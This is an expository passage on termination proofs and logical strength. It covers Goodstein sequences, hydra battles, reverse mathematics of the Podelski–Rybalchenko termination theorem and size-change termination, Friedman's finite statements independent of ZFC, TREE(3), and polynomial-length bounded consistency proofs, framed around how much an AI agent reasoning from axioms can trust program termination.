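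The first widely recognised example was Paris and Harrington's theorem of 1977, which strengthens a result of Frank Ramsey. Number some items from 1 to N, and give every group of k items one of r colours. Ramsey's theorem is that if N is large enough, some set of at least m items has all its k-member groups in one colour. Paris and Harrington also required the set to have at least as many members as the smallest number in it. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves Ramsey's theorem, but with the extra requirement the necessary N grows too fast for PA to prove that it always exists.

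Cheng points out that PA proves all three results equivalent to the claim that whenever PA proves a program halts, the program does halt. This is Aaronson's minimum requirement for any axioms. PA can prove that, for every starting number, it contains a proof that the sequence ends, but it can't conclude from this that every sequence ends. An agent that relies on PA's halting proofs already has good reason to accept Goodstein's theorem.

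### Proving termination beyond PA

PA's limit doesn't apply to an agent that accepts induction up to ε₀, which ZFC proves. Researchers have tested how far such reasoning can be automated in term rewriting, where a program is a list of rules for replacing one pattern of symbols with another.

*Tools in Term Rewriting for Education* (Winkler and Middeldorp, 2020) illustrates a common method of proving that a process ends, using a game on a row of black and white beans. One rule replaces two adjacent black beans with four white ones, so the row can get longer. In the proof, a white bean turns a number x into x + 1, and a black bean turns it into 4x + 1. Two black beans therefore turn x into 16x + 5, while four white beans turn it into x + 4, which is smaller. The other three rules also lower the result. Whole numbers can't fall forever, so the game ends.

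In 1979 the computer scientist David Gries argued that programmers should prefer whole numbers to more complicated orderings, since a halting program always has some whole number of steps left. Dershowitz and Moser reply that this assumes such a number exists, and that proving it does for the hydra requires induction up to ε₀. Polynomials like those in the bean game can't work for the hydra, since they only succeed when the number of steps is at most doubly exponential.

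In 1998 Hélène Touzet used ordinals in place of whole numbers and proved by hand that an 11-rule encoding of the hydra terminates. Her rules cover only one strategy and hydras of limited height, so PA can also prove that those battles end. Dershowitz and Moser removed the height limit with six rules, which corrected a system that had appeared in a 1990 survey and did not simulate the game properly. Their proof, also by hand, combines ordinals with dependency pairs, a technique for tracing how one function call can lead to another and looking for something that decreases around each loop. Blanchette (2017), in *Termination of the hydra battle*, later used the proof checker Isabelle to verify that the battle ends, following Dershowitz and Moser's definitions of the game.

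*Beyond Polynomials and Peano Arithmetic* (Zankl, Winkler and Middeldorp, 2014) gave the first automatic termination proof for a system with such long runs. It presents 13 rules that simulate Goodstein sequences, so a proof that the rules terminate also proves Goodstein's theorem. The program, TTT2, assigns each symbol an ordinal formula with unknown whole-number coefficients. No rule may raise the ordinal, and some rules must lower it. TTT2 translates these requirements into logical constraints, with about 300,000 clauses for the Goodstein rules, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy them. The program then uses matrices to handle the rules that leave the ordinal unchanged. It proved termination in about nine seconds for the Goodstein rules and twelve for Touzet's hydra.

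A fairly simple program can prove a theorem that Peano arithmetic cannot. But its designers supplied the crucial assumption, that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ can decrease forever, and the program only had to find the coefficients. Other general termination methods also depend on the axioms they assume.

Extra axioms don't make the search easy, though. TTT2 failed on the faulty 1990 system, even though that system does terminate. In *Hydra Battles and AC Termination*, Hirokawa and Middeldorp (2025) wrote 14 rules that cover every strategy Hercules could follow and proved by hand that they terminate. None of the tools in the relevant category of the 2024 Termination Competition could prove this. Hand proofs can also be wrong, and Hirokawa and Middeldorp report a critical mistake in their earlier termination proof.

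### How much it helps to know that a program stops

Suppose an agent can start a program that computes the Goodstein sequence from 4 and makes a payment when the sequence reaches 0. The agent can be certain that the payment would eventually come. But reaching 0 takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps, and a computer that had performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10²⁶. The program will still be running at any deadline that could matter, and PA can prove that too.

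This applies to any program whose running time grows too fast for PA to prove that it always halts. On at least some inputs, it runs too long for anyone to wait for the result. Knowing that it always halts may still be useful to someone who never intends to run it, such as a mathematician who needs a function to have a value for every input. A proof in ZFC is enough for that.

PA can also fail to prove that a fast program always stops, though for a different reason. One example is a program that takes a number n, checks whether n codes a PA proof that 0 = 1, loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. If PA is consistent, the program stops quickly on every input, but PA cannot prove that it always stops, because PA would then prove its own consistency. An agent might well have to wait for such a program, but somebody would have had to write it with PA in mind.

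Goodstein sequences are more natural than that, although Goodstein designed them to match Gentzen's ordinals. Dershowitz and Moser wrote the hydra game as an ordinary-looking program of about twenty lines that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Stronger axioms also leave such examples. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) describes a variant of the Goodstein process whose termination is independent of ID₂, a theory much stronger than PA, and Harvey Friedman has found finite combinatorial statements that ZFC cannot prove.

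Richard Elwes asks, in *Concrete Incompleteness 1*, whether people working in number theory or combinatorics are liable to run into statements like these, or whether such statements are just curiosities. Cheng finds examples in combinatorics, graph theory and number theory, but knows of none from analysis, where functions usually grow much more slowly. There is also some evidence from software. Zankl and colleagues ran their ordinal method on 1,463 problems from the standard collection for testing termination tools. It proved termination for 329 of them, none of which had previously been open.

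## How strong the axioms behind termination checkers are

Proving Goodstein's theorem requires axioms stronger than PA, but the tools that check whether ordinary programs stop rely on much weaker principles. Logicians have worked out how weak those principles are by using reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs.

### Proving axioms from theorems

Reverse mathematics usually works in second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. These sets can encode real numbers, continuous functions and countable graphs, so the language covers a good deal of mathematics. The axioms are mostly comprehension axioms, which state that the numbers with a certain property form a set, and induction axioms. Logicians weaken a system by restricting which properties these axioms can use.

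The usual base system is RCA₀, short for "recursive comprehension axiom". Roughly, it guarantees the existence of only those sets whose membership an algorithm can decide. It allows induction only for properties of the form "some number passes a check that a computer can carry out", a limit that PA does not have.

Suppose RCA₀ cannot prove a theorem on its own but can with an extra axiom. To show that no weaker axiom would be enough, a logician adds the theorem to RCA₀ and tries to prove the axiom. As nLab's *reverse mathematics* explains, this reverses the usual direction of mathematics, which is from axioms to theorems. If the proof succeeds, the theorem and the axiom are equivalent over RCA₀.

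König's lemma, for example, says that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children has an infinite branch. It is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, which guarantees a set for every property that the language of arithmetic can express. The proof that the lemma implies arithmetical comprehension uses the halting problem. Running all programs in parallel produces a list of those that halt, in the order in which they halt. RCA₀ cannot prove that the halting programs form a set, because no algorithm can decide which programs will appear in the list.

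We can now build a tree in which each branch labels program 0, program 1 and so on with either the program's position in the list of halting programs or "never halts". A position is allowed only if it is correct, and a branch of length n ends if any of the first n programs in the list is labelled "never halts". Each node has at most two children, and there are branches of every finite length, so König's lemma provides an infinite branch. All its labels are correct, since a halting program labelled "never halts" would eventually appear in the list and end the branch. The infinite branch therefore determines the set of halting programs. The same construction works for other lists, which is enough to prove arithmetical comprehension.

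The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* describes five main systems, each stronger than the one before:

| System | Main axiom | A theorem at this level |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | computable sets exist | A continuous function that changes sign on an interval has a zero there. |
| WKL₀ | König's lemma for trees whose branches are sequences of 0s and 1s | A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. |
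| ACA₀ | arithmetical comprehension | A bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. |
| ATR₀ | arithmetical comprehension, repeated along any well-ordering | Of two countable well-orderings, one is always an initial part of the other or a copy of it. |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | comprehension for properties that refer to all sets of whole numbers | A closed set of real numbers consists of a countable set and a closed set with no isolated points. |

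RCA₀ proves the theorem in its row, and each of the other four theorems is equivalent over RCA₀ to the axiom beside it. Researchers have classified theorems from real and complex analysis, countable algebra, combinatorics and logic in this way. ACA₀ is enough to prove a large share of them, and it proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers as PA. All five systems are far weaker than ZFC.

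### Friedman's conjecture

Friedman (1999) made a much bolder claim in *grand conjectures*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He conjectured that every theorem about finite objects published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, can be proved in elementary function arithmetic (EFA). EFA has the axioms of Robinson arithmetic and the rules for exponents, but it allows induction only for properties that a search up to a stated limit can check. It can prove that a function always has a value only if some tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds that function. So it cannot prove that a tower of n twos exists for every n, although PA and even RCA₀ can.

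The conjecture is still open, and confirming more cases could never settle it, because the journal keeps publishing. Some natural finite theorems cannot be proved in EFA. One is Szemerédi's regularity lemma, according to which any large graph can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. Timothy Gowers showed in 1997 that the number of parts needed can grow like a tower of twos whose height increases with the accuracy required. But Szemerédi did not publish the lemma in the *Annals*, and theorems like it seem uncommon.

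The best-known test case is Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published his proof in the *Annals* in 1995, so the conjecture implies that EFA can prove the theorem. The published proof cites work by Alexander Grothendieck, who used "universes", sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. McLarty (2010), in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, asked whether the theorem needs axioms beyond ZFC or can be proved in PA or a weaker system, and wrote that the answers were not entirely known.

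McLarty later showed that finite-order arithmetic is enough for Grothendieck's tools, as Science News reported. This system has whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, sets of those sets, and so on through any finite number of levels. Friedman called the result a "clarifying first step" and thought axioms about arithmetic alone would eventually be enough. In another message, *FLT and ZFC, again*, he had asked whether third-order, second-order, first-order arithmetic or even EFA would be enough.

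A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem now exists, but it doesn't answer these questions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days in August 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the proof follows the original argument from the 1990s, not the modern one he had been formalising. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* notes that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so it leaves no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. But Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, so the proof doesn't show whether the theorem can be proved in EFA.

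The history of Fermat's last theorem shows that a published proof can use much stronger axioms than the theorem needs. This also happened with a theorem behind several termination checkers.

### The termination theorem

In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko proved a theorem that lets a checker combine several simple reasons for a program to stop. A program's state consists of the values of its variables and the current position in the code. A relation between earlier and later states is well-founded if no sequence of states can follow it forever. For example, "x is smaller than before" is well-founded if x is always a non-negative whole number.

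According to the termination theorem, a program always stops if and only if finitely many well-founded relations cover every run. The relations cover a run if, for any two moments in it, at least one relation holds between the earlier state and the later one.

Covering only single steps would not be enough. For example, a program might switch a variable between 0 and 1 forever. The relations "it changed from 0 to 1" and "it changed from 1 to 0" are both well-founded, since neither can hold twice in a row, and together they cover every step. But after two steps the variable is back at its original value, and neither relation covers that pair of moments.

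The usual proof uses Ramsey's theorem for pairs, an infinite relative of the theorem that Paris and Harrington strengthened: if every pair of whole numbers has one of finitely many colours, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in the same colour. If a program ran forever while finitely many well-founded relations covered the run, we could number the moments of the run, give each relation its own colour, and colour each pair of moments by a relation that holds between them. By Ramsey's theorem, there would be an infinite set of moments whose pairs all have the same colour. The steps from each of these moments to the next would then follow a single relation forever, which is impossible because the relation is well-founded.

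### A loop on two counters

Take two whole numbers, x and y. As long as both are above 0, the user chooses one of two moves:

- **Reset:** subtract 1 from x and change y to any whole number.
- **Countdown:** leave x as it is and subtract 1 from y.

One possible run is (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1), (0, 7). The user could have chosen a million instead of 3, so neither y nor x + y has to fall at every step.

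Between any two moments in a run, at least one of two relations holds: "x is smaller than before" or "y is smaller than before". If there was a reset between them, x is smaller at the later moment, because a reset lowers x and no move raises it. If there was no reset, every move was a countdown, so y is smaller. Both relations are well-founded, so the loop stops whatever the user does.

The ordinal ω·x + y also falls at every step, which gives another proof. *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices* (Gasarch, 2011) compares the two approaches on a similar program. An ordinal proof needs an ordering that combines the variables, but only has to cover one step at a time. The Ramsey proof can treat each variable separately, though it has to cover sequences of steps of any length.

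### How much of Ramsey's theorem is necessary

The termination theorem seemed to Gasarch to need the full strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs. He asked for a natural example showing that it did, and he asked whether the two theorems were equivalent. Steila and Yokoyama (2018), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*, showed that the theorems are not equivalent and that no such example exists.

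The proof above uses only the colours of pairs of neighbouring moments in the infinite set, so a weaker form of Ramsey's theorem is enough. It gives an infinite increasing sequence of numbers in which all pairs of consecutive terms have the same colour, while other pairs may have any colour. Steila and Yokoyama proved that, for any fixed number of relations, the termination theorem is equivalent to this weak form over RCA₀.

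The reverse direction uses a program that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. Suppose some colouring of all pairs of whole numbers has no infinite sequence of the required kind. For each colour, take the relation that leads from a smaller number to a larger one when their pair has that colour. Each relation is well-founded, because following it forever would produce a sequence of the required kind. Together the relations cover every pair of moments in the count. The termination theorem would then imply that the count stops, but it runs forever.

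The weak form is strictly weaker than Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which is weaker than ACA₀. RCA₀ cannot prove the weak form, but adding it to RCA₀ allows few new conclusions about running times. Steila and Yokoyama used a slightly stronger system that proves a function total only if it is primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The system proves that every run of a program is finite if each step follows a primitive recursive rule with no choices and each covering relation has a primitive recursive limit on how long a sequence can follow it. A primitive recursive function must therefore bound the program's running time.

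They also gave more specific bounds. Let F₀(x) = x + 1, and let Fₙ₊₁(x) be the result of applying Fₙ to x repeatedly, x + 1 times in all. Then

- F₁(x) = 2x + 1.
- F₂(x) = (x + 1)·2^(x + 1) − 1.
- F₃(x) eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

If k relations cover the runs, and Fₕ bounds both the growth in one step and how long a sequence can follow each relation, then Fₖ₊ₕ₊₅ bounds the running time. This bound is usually far larger than the actual running time. Steila and Yokoyama give a version of the two-counter loop that replaces (x, y) with (y, 2^(x + y)) when x is larger than y, and otherwise subtracts 1 from y. Starting from (3, 2), the loop stops after 41 steps, although the general bound for two relations is F₇ at best. No such bound applies to the loop with free resets, since the user can make y as large as they like.

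A partial converse holds. If Fₖ bounds the running time of a deterministic program, then k + 2 relations cover its runs, and each relation allows at most about x + 1 consecutive steps from state x. But the relations in Steila and Yokoyama's proof are not computable, so the proof doesn't help a checker find them.

### Size-change termination

In 2001, Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced size-change termination, a method that can prove that a program stops even when its functions call themselves. The method draws a graph for each call, with arrows from the old arguments to the new ones. A strict arrow means the new value is smaller, and a weak arrow means it is no larger. If every possible infinite sequence of calls contains a chain of arrows that is strict infinitely often, the program must stop, because whole numbers cannot fall forever.

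The checker can't examine every infinite sequence directly, so it uses an equivalent finite test. It joins graphs end to end until it obtains no new ones, which must happen because there are only finitely many possible graphs. Then it checks that every graph that stays the same when joined to itself has a strict arrow from some argument to itself.

The Ackermann function is a good example:

- A(0, y) = y + 1.
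- A(x, 0) = A(x − 1, 1) if x is above 0.
- A(x, y) = A(x − 1, A(x, y − 1)) if both are above 0.

This function grows faster than any primitive recursive function, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. But the test needs only two graphs. The calls that lower x have a strict arrow from x to x and no arrow for y, since the new y might be larger than the old one. The inner call A(x, y − 1) has a weak arrow from x to x and a strict one from y to y. Joining these graphs in any order gives one of the same two, and both have the required strict arrow, so the function passes the test.

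Lee and his colleagues used Ramsey's theorem for pairs to prove that the finite test is equivalent to the condition on infinite sequences. In *The strength of the SCT criterion*, Frittaion, Steila and Yokoyama (2016) found that this theorem is far stronger than necessary. The equivalence needs exactly one more level of induction than RCA₀ has, namely induction for properties of the form "there is a number x such that every number y passes a check". This induction has the same strength as the principle that, in any infinite sequence of finitely many colours, the colours that occur infinitely often form a set. PA has induction at this level and every higher one.

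Proving that the method is sound, meaning that every program that passes the test stops, takes stronger axioms. RCA₀ can verify that the Ackermann function passes, but it cannot prove that the function always has a value, so it cannot prove soundness. The standard proof assumes that a program runs forever, arranges its calls in a tree and uses König's lemma to find an infinite branch. In *The strength of SCT soundness*, Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues (2017) showed that this step requires ACA₀ and gave another proof that avoids it. Their proof assigns an ordinal below ω^(ω^ω) to each stage of a computation and shows that the ordinals would keep decreasing if the computation never ended. They proved that soundness is equivalent over RCA₀ to the claim that there is no infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals below ω^(ω^ω).

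That ordinal is far below ε₀, the first ordinal for which PA cannot prove such claims. For tail-recursive programs, in which a function calls itself only as its last step, ω^ω is enough, and the running times have primitive recursive bounds.

### Why termination proofs fail

Gasarch lists Terminator, AProVE and ACL2 among the tools that use such methods. ACA₀ proves all the general theorems described above, so switching from PA to ZFC would seldom help a tool that relies on them. When such a tool fails on a program that does stop, it more likely ran out of time or lacked a suitable invariant, a fact about the variables that holds throughout the run.

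In one of Gasarch's examples, a simple termination test fails because it leaves out one expression. While x and y are both above 0, the user replaces (x, y) with either (x − 1, x) or (y − 2, x + 1). The loop always stops, but the test looks for a variable smaller than its own earlier value, and the second move computes the new x from the old y and the new y from the old x. The test succeeds, without stronger axioms, if it also tracks x + y, which the second move lowers by 1. Podelski and Rybalchenko found a proof for this loop by hand, and their checker later found it automatically.

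Gasarch describes a procedure for such tests that answers either "yes" or "I do not know". The second answer, like any failed search for a proof, is little evidence of independence, so an agent that gets it would usually do better to try other invariants than to look for stronger axioms.

These results, however, are about methods that people built for the kinds of code they write. Programmers usually have some reason to expect a loop to stop, such as a counter that runs down or a list that gets shorter, and the methods look for reasons like these. An AI system that searched through many programs for a fast one might choose code that nobody had written with such a reason in mind, perhaps with a loop like Antihydra's.

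The termination theorem can be proved from modest axioms, but a particular application of it may need stronger ones. For any program that always stops, the single relation "this state comes later in the same run" is well-founded and covers every run. But proving that this relation is well-founded amounts to proving that the program stops. For a program that computes Goodstein sequences, that proof requires induction up to ε₀. Gasarch also notes that deciding whether a program stops on every sequence of user inputs is much harder than the halting problem. Any sound axioms will therefore leave unsettled whether some of these programs always stop, including some that do.

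A developer can avoid much of this risk by requiring a proof that the code terminates. ACL2 accepts a recursive function into its logic only after proving that some measure decreases with each recursive call. The measure's values can be any ordinals below ε₀. An AI system writing for ACL2 would have to provide a suitable measure or write a different program. However, ACL2 would also reject some useful programs that do terminate.

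## Harvey Friedman's finite statements and the length of their proofs

The theorems behind termination checkers use only a small part of ZFC. By contrast, Friedman has been looking since 1967 for simple statements about finite or countable objects that ZFC cannot settle but that follow from large cardinal axioms. If ordinary mathematics contains many of these, an agent that reasons in ZFC could run into one even if no adversary poses it.

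In *Comments on Feferman on Hellman* (Friedman, 2006), Friedman says he decided early on that the yes-or-no problems mathematicians had already posed outside set theory were very unlikely to need strong axioms. So he began to write new statements, of a kind he thought mathematicians would eventually have reached on their own. He prefers universal statements, because a finite calculation would refute one if it were false. In *828*, a numbered posting to a mailing list, Friedman (2019) compares this with physics, where scientists pay little attention to a theory that no experiment could refute.

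### Stable maximal cliques

One of his simplest examples appears in *826* (Friedman, 2018). It concerns graphs, which consist of points called vertices and edges that join some pairs of them. For a whole number k, the vertices are all the lists of k rational numbers between 0 and k. The statement uses four terms:

- A graph is order-invariant if the presence of an edge between two vertices depends only on how their 2k numbers compare, meaning which are smaller, equal or larger.
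- A clique is a set of vertices in which an edge joins every pair.
- A clique is maximal if no other vertex has an edge to all its members.
- A clique is stable if, for every p below 1, it contains (p, 1, 2, …, k − 1) exactly when it contains (p, 2, 3, …, k).

Friedman's statement is that, for every k, every order-invariant graph on these vertices has a stable maximal clique.

When k is 2, the vertices are the points with rational coordinates in a square with sides of length 2. Suppose an edge joins two points when one is both higher and further right than the other. A clique is then a set of points that climbs from left to right. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is a maximal clique, because any other point is directly above or below a point on the line, or is to the right of (1, 2) and no higher. But it isn't stable, since it contains (½, 1) and not (½, 2). The diagonal from (0, 0) to (2,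 2) is also a maximal clique. It is stable, because it contains no point (p, 1) or (p, 2) with p below 1.

Finding a maximal clique is easy if it need not be stable. One can list all the vertices and keep each one that has an edge to every vertex kept so far. In a comment on Lipton and Regan's (2018) blog post *A Quest For Simple Hard Statements*, Joe Shipman explains that such a procedure cannot ensure that the clique is both maximal and stable.

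Although the cliques are infinite, the statement is equivalent to a universal one. For each k, there are only finitely many order-invariant graphs, because there are only finitely many ways to order 2k numbers, counting ties. For each graph, elementary logic can express the requirements for a stable maximal clique, along with axioms for an ordering like that of the rationals. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if nothing satisfies these requirements and axioms together, some finite proof derives a contradiction from them. A program could search for such a contradiction for every k and every graph, and it would halt if and only if Friedman's statement were false.

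Friedman sketches the proof from large cardinals for a closely related statement. He replaces the rationals with a much longer ordering, made from a large cardinal λ, and builds a maximal clique there in λ steps. The large cardinal axiom implies that there are ordinals α₁ < α₂ < … below λ that can be substituted for one another, in the way that stability requires, without changing which vertices are in the clique. He then extracts a countable part of this structure that is ordered like the rationals. Renaming α₁ as 1, α₂ as 2 and so on gives the original graph with a clique of the required kind.

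### Published and unpublished proofs

Friedman claims that the clique statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, a system that adds fairly mild large cardinal axioms to ZFC. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) report in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* that set theorists widely regard SRP as consistent. If Friedman is right about the equivalence, a ZFC proof of the clique statement would also prove that ZFC is consistent, so no such proof exists if ZFC is consistent.

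The equivalence needs a proof in each direction. Friedman's *Concrete Mathematical Incompleteness*, a 2018 book chapter, derives statements of this type from large cardinals but leaves the proof that those axioms are needed to a later book. In *468* (Friedman, 2011), he reported a serious problem with a manuscript on an earlier version. He announced in *522* (Friedman, 2014) that ZFC was not enough, but in 2018 he still called the proof of this the "missing major result". In July 2022 he intended to present it in full at lectures that September, according to *940* (Friedman, 2022). Without a complete proof that other logicians have checked, it remains possible that ZFC can prove the clique statement.

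The 7,910-state Turing machine of 2016 depends on a related statement, in which explicit limits on the size of the numbers make every search finite. Yedidia and Aaronson cite a manuscript by Friedman for the proof that the statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, and they changed one of the manuscript's definitions on his private advice. The later machines that search directly for a contradiction in ZF avoid this weakness because they don't need the equivalence.

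Some of Friedman's other results have full proofs. His *Finite functions and the necessary use of large cardinals* appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998. Williamson's *On the difficulty of proving P equals NP in ZFC* (2019) describes the related Jump Free Theorem, whose proof is in a manuscript that draws on the *Annals* paper. The theorem follows from the existence of n-subtle cardinals, a graded series of large cardinals, for every n. If those axioms are consistent, assuming that n-subtle cardinals exist for one fixed n is not enough to prove the theorem. The 1998 paper is an exception to a literal reading of the conjecture Friedman made a year later, that weak axioms can prove every finite theorem in the *Annals*. He presumably meant theorems that nobody had designed to need strong axioms.

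Friedman's Boolean relation theory fills about 800 pages on his website, according to *827* (Friedman, 2019). It includes a template for statements about two functions and three infinite sets of whole numbers, A, B and C. The template has eight places for these letters, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 statements. Friedman proved that large cardinal axioms settle all of them. Only 12 need such axioms, and these are the same apart from symmetry. The weak system RCA₀ proves or refutes the other 6,549. Independence from ZFC is therefore rare even in a family that Friedman selected for its connection with large cardinals.

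### The dispute over naturalness

The logician Solomon Feferman, the best-known sceptic, wrote in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics* (2006) that the relevance of Gödel's theorems to mathematics outside logic was "very much unsubstantiated", though he found the efforts to establish it tantalising. He pointed out that nobody had found an independent statement of the Paris–Harrington type whose truth had been an open conjecture beforehand. He was also suspicious of the hard case in Boolean relation theory, because changing almost any letter in it produces an easy statement.

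Friedman replied that he had never claimed the hard case was natural by itself. He considered the whole list of 6,561 statements natural, and the isolation of the hard case one of its most striking features. He reported that several famous mathematicians with no background in logic had each called the classification "beautiful". He also argued that mathematics is very young, and that people have reached the statements they have so far by historical accident.

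That may be a good defence of the statements as mathematics, but whether an agent meets independent questions depends on what comes up in its work, and here the two men largely agreed. Friedman didn't expect existing problems to be independent, and in *My Forty Years on His Shoulders* (Friedman, 2006) he conceded that his results were "very limited in scope".

Shipman suggests discounting the lack of examples somewhat, because mathematicians gravitate towards areas where they can prove things and so may have abandoned the areas where large cardinals are necessary. An AI system could follow different incentives, but it would presumably also spend most of its time on questions where it makes progress.

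There are better natural examples of statements that weaker axioms cannot prove. The graph minor theorem, which Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, implies that in any infinite list of finite graphs, one can be obtained from a later one by deleting and merging parts. Graph theorists wanted this result for its own sake. Friedman, Robertson and Seymour showed that Π¹₁-CA₀, the strongest of the five main systems of reverse mathematics, cannot prove the theorem, although ZFC can.

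Cheng lists further examples for PA. The Kanamori–McAloon principle is a relative of Ramsey's theorem for functions whose value on a set is below the set's smallest member. According to the worm principle, a list of numbers that shrinks and regrows at one end, much like the hydra, always becomes empty eventually. Like Goodstein's theorem, every example on Cheng's list is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA's halting proofs are reliable, so an agent that met all of them would face only one new question.

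### Kruskal's theorem and TREE(3)

Even when axioms can settle a question, the shortest proof may be too long to write down. Friedman found an extreme example in Joseph Kruskal's 1960 theorem about trees.

Each tree here is finite and has a root. One tree embeds in another if we can match each of its vertices to a different vertex of the other so that branching points correspond. This means that if the paths from two vertices to the root first meet at a third vertex, the paths from their matches must first meet at the third vertex's match. If the vertices have labels, matched vertices must have the same label. Kruskal's theorem implies that in any infinite sequence of trees with labels from a finite set, some tree embeds in a later one.

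In Friedman's finite form, the i-th tree in the sequence has at most i vertices. TREE(k) is the length of the longest such sequence, with k labels, in which no tree embeds in a later one.

With one label, the first tree is a single vertex, which embeds in every tree that could follow, so TREE(1) = 1. With two labels, a sequence can start with a red vertex, continue with two connected blue vertices and end with a single blue vertex. Any fourth tree would contain a red or a blue vertex, so an earlier tree would embed in it. No other sequence is longer, so TREE(2) = 3.

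TREE(3) is finite but extremely large. To see why TREE(k) is always finite, suppose that for some k there were suitable sequences of every length. Each sequence has only finitely many possible extensions by one tree, so König's lemma would give an infinite sequence in which no tree embeds in a later one, contradicting Kruskal's theorem. The argument, including a proof of Kruskal's theorem, takes a few pages of ordinary mathematics and can be formalised in ZFC.

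Feferman at first objected that this finite form was unnatural but later partly withdrew the objection. Friedman replied that limiting growth is a standard way to turn an infinite theorem into a finite one. He added that Andreas Weiermann and others had since studied such limits for their own sake and found sharp thresholds at which statements become unprovable.

The claim that TREE(3) exists is equivalent to the claim that a certain program halts, so even very weak axioms can prove it by listing the program's steps. But Friedman (2006) states in *273:Sigma01/optimal/size* that any proof in ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, which is ACA₀ plus a strong form of induction along well-orderings, has at least 2^[1000] symbols, where 2^[1000] is an exponential tower of 1,000 twos.

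The reason is that any proof in this system of at most 2^[1000] symbols that a program halts also yields a limit on how long the program runs. Friedman shows how to extract this limit, then constructs a sequence of trees with three labels that is longer than any such limit. A program can try all the allowed sequences, one length at a time, and halt when it reaches a length at which every sequence has a tree that embeds in a later one. This program must run for more than TREE(3) steps, so the system has no proof of at most 2^[1000] symbols that it halts.

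Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, notes that stronger axioms generally allow much shorter proofs of some statements that weaker axioms can also prove. TREE(3) is an extreme example, but it matters as little to practical decisions as the long Goodstein sequences do.

### Ruling out short contradictions

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but Friedman asked in 1979 what happens if we only try to rule out contradictions with proofs up to a given length. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in the system T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, n) by checking every string of at most n symbols, but even with a two-symbol alphabet and n = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check.

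There is a much shorter way. Pudlák proved that for a wide class of systems, including PA and ZF, the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in T itself has a length that is at most polynomial in n. The proof works like this:

1. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols.
2. T cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas of limited complexity.
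3. Using this definition, T proves that every axiom of limited complexity is true and that the rules of inference lead only from true formulas to true formulas.
4. T also proves that 0 = 1 is false, so no proof with at most n symbols can end in it.

The definition in the second step gets longer as n grows, so these arguments don't combine into a single proof in T that covers every n. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) discusses a similar result from 1952, that PA proves the consistency of each finite part of its own axioms. No single finite part is enough for all of those proofs.

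Friedman also showed that the shortest proof of Con(T, n) has length at least n^ε for some ε > 0. His argument is a version of Gödel's that uses a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof with at most n symbols". For systems with finitely many axioms and a convenient rule for naming objects, Pudlák improved the lower bound to roughly n/(log n)² and the upper bound to a constant multiple of n.

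A stronger system that proves T is consistent can give an even shorter proof, because it only needs to substitute n into that result. The length of the proof then depends on how many digits n has. If n is a billion, it has 30 binary digits.

### Trust over a fixed horizon

Suppose an agent has a million-symbol proof in T that a controller never enters a fault state, and the agent cares only about runs whose records would take at most a billion symbols. If the controller entered the fault state during such a run, the record would give a proof in T that it had done so. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction in T of not much more than 1.001 billion symbols. Ruling out contradictions up to that length is therefore enough to rule out a fault in the runs the agent cares about.

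The computation this requires grows polynomially with the horizon, whereas checking every possible proof takes exponential computation. A formal proof of a billion symbols is also no longer implausible, since Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. But the degree of the polynomial matters. If the length grew as n², the proof in this example would have about 10¹⁸ symbols, and the agent would do better to accept a stronger system.

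These proofs give no independent evidence that T is reliable. Pudlák points out that a consistency proof is useless if it comes from a system we have no prior reason to believe consistent. These proofs are useful to an agent that already accepts T but is designed to act only on proofs. Such an agent can justify relying on T's proofs up to a fixed length, although it can never justify relying on all of them.

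Proofs are probably much longer when a weaker system has to rule out contradictions up to a given length in a stronger one. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves S consistent, the proofs of Con(T, n) in S grow faster than any polynomial in n. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that, if the conjecture is true, any proof that someone who accepts only a weak system could check would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. She might therefore reasonably keep looking for longer contradictions.

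A theory can sometimes give short proofs of bounded consistency for a slightly stronger theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus a weakened consistency statement that PA cannot prove.

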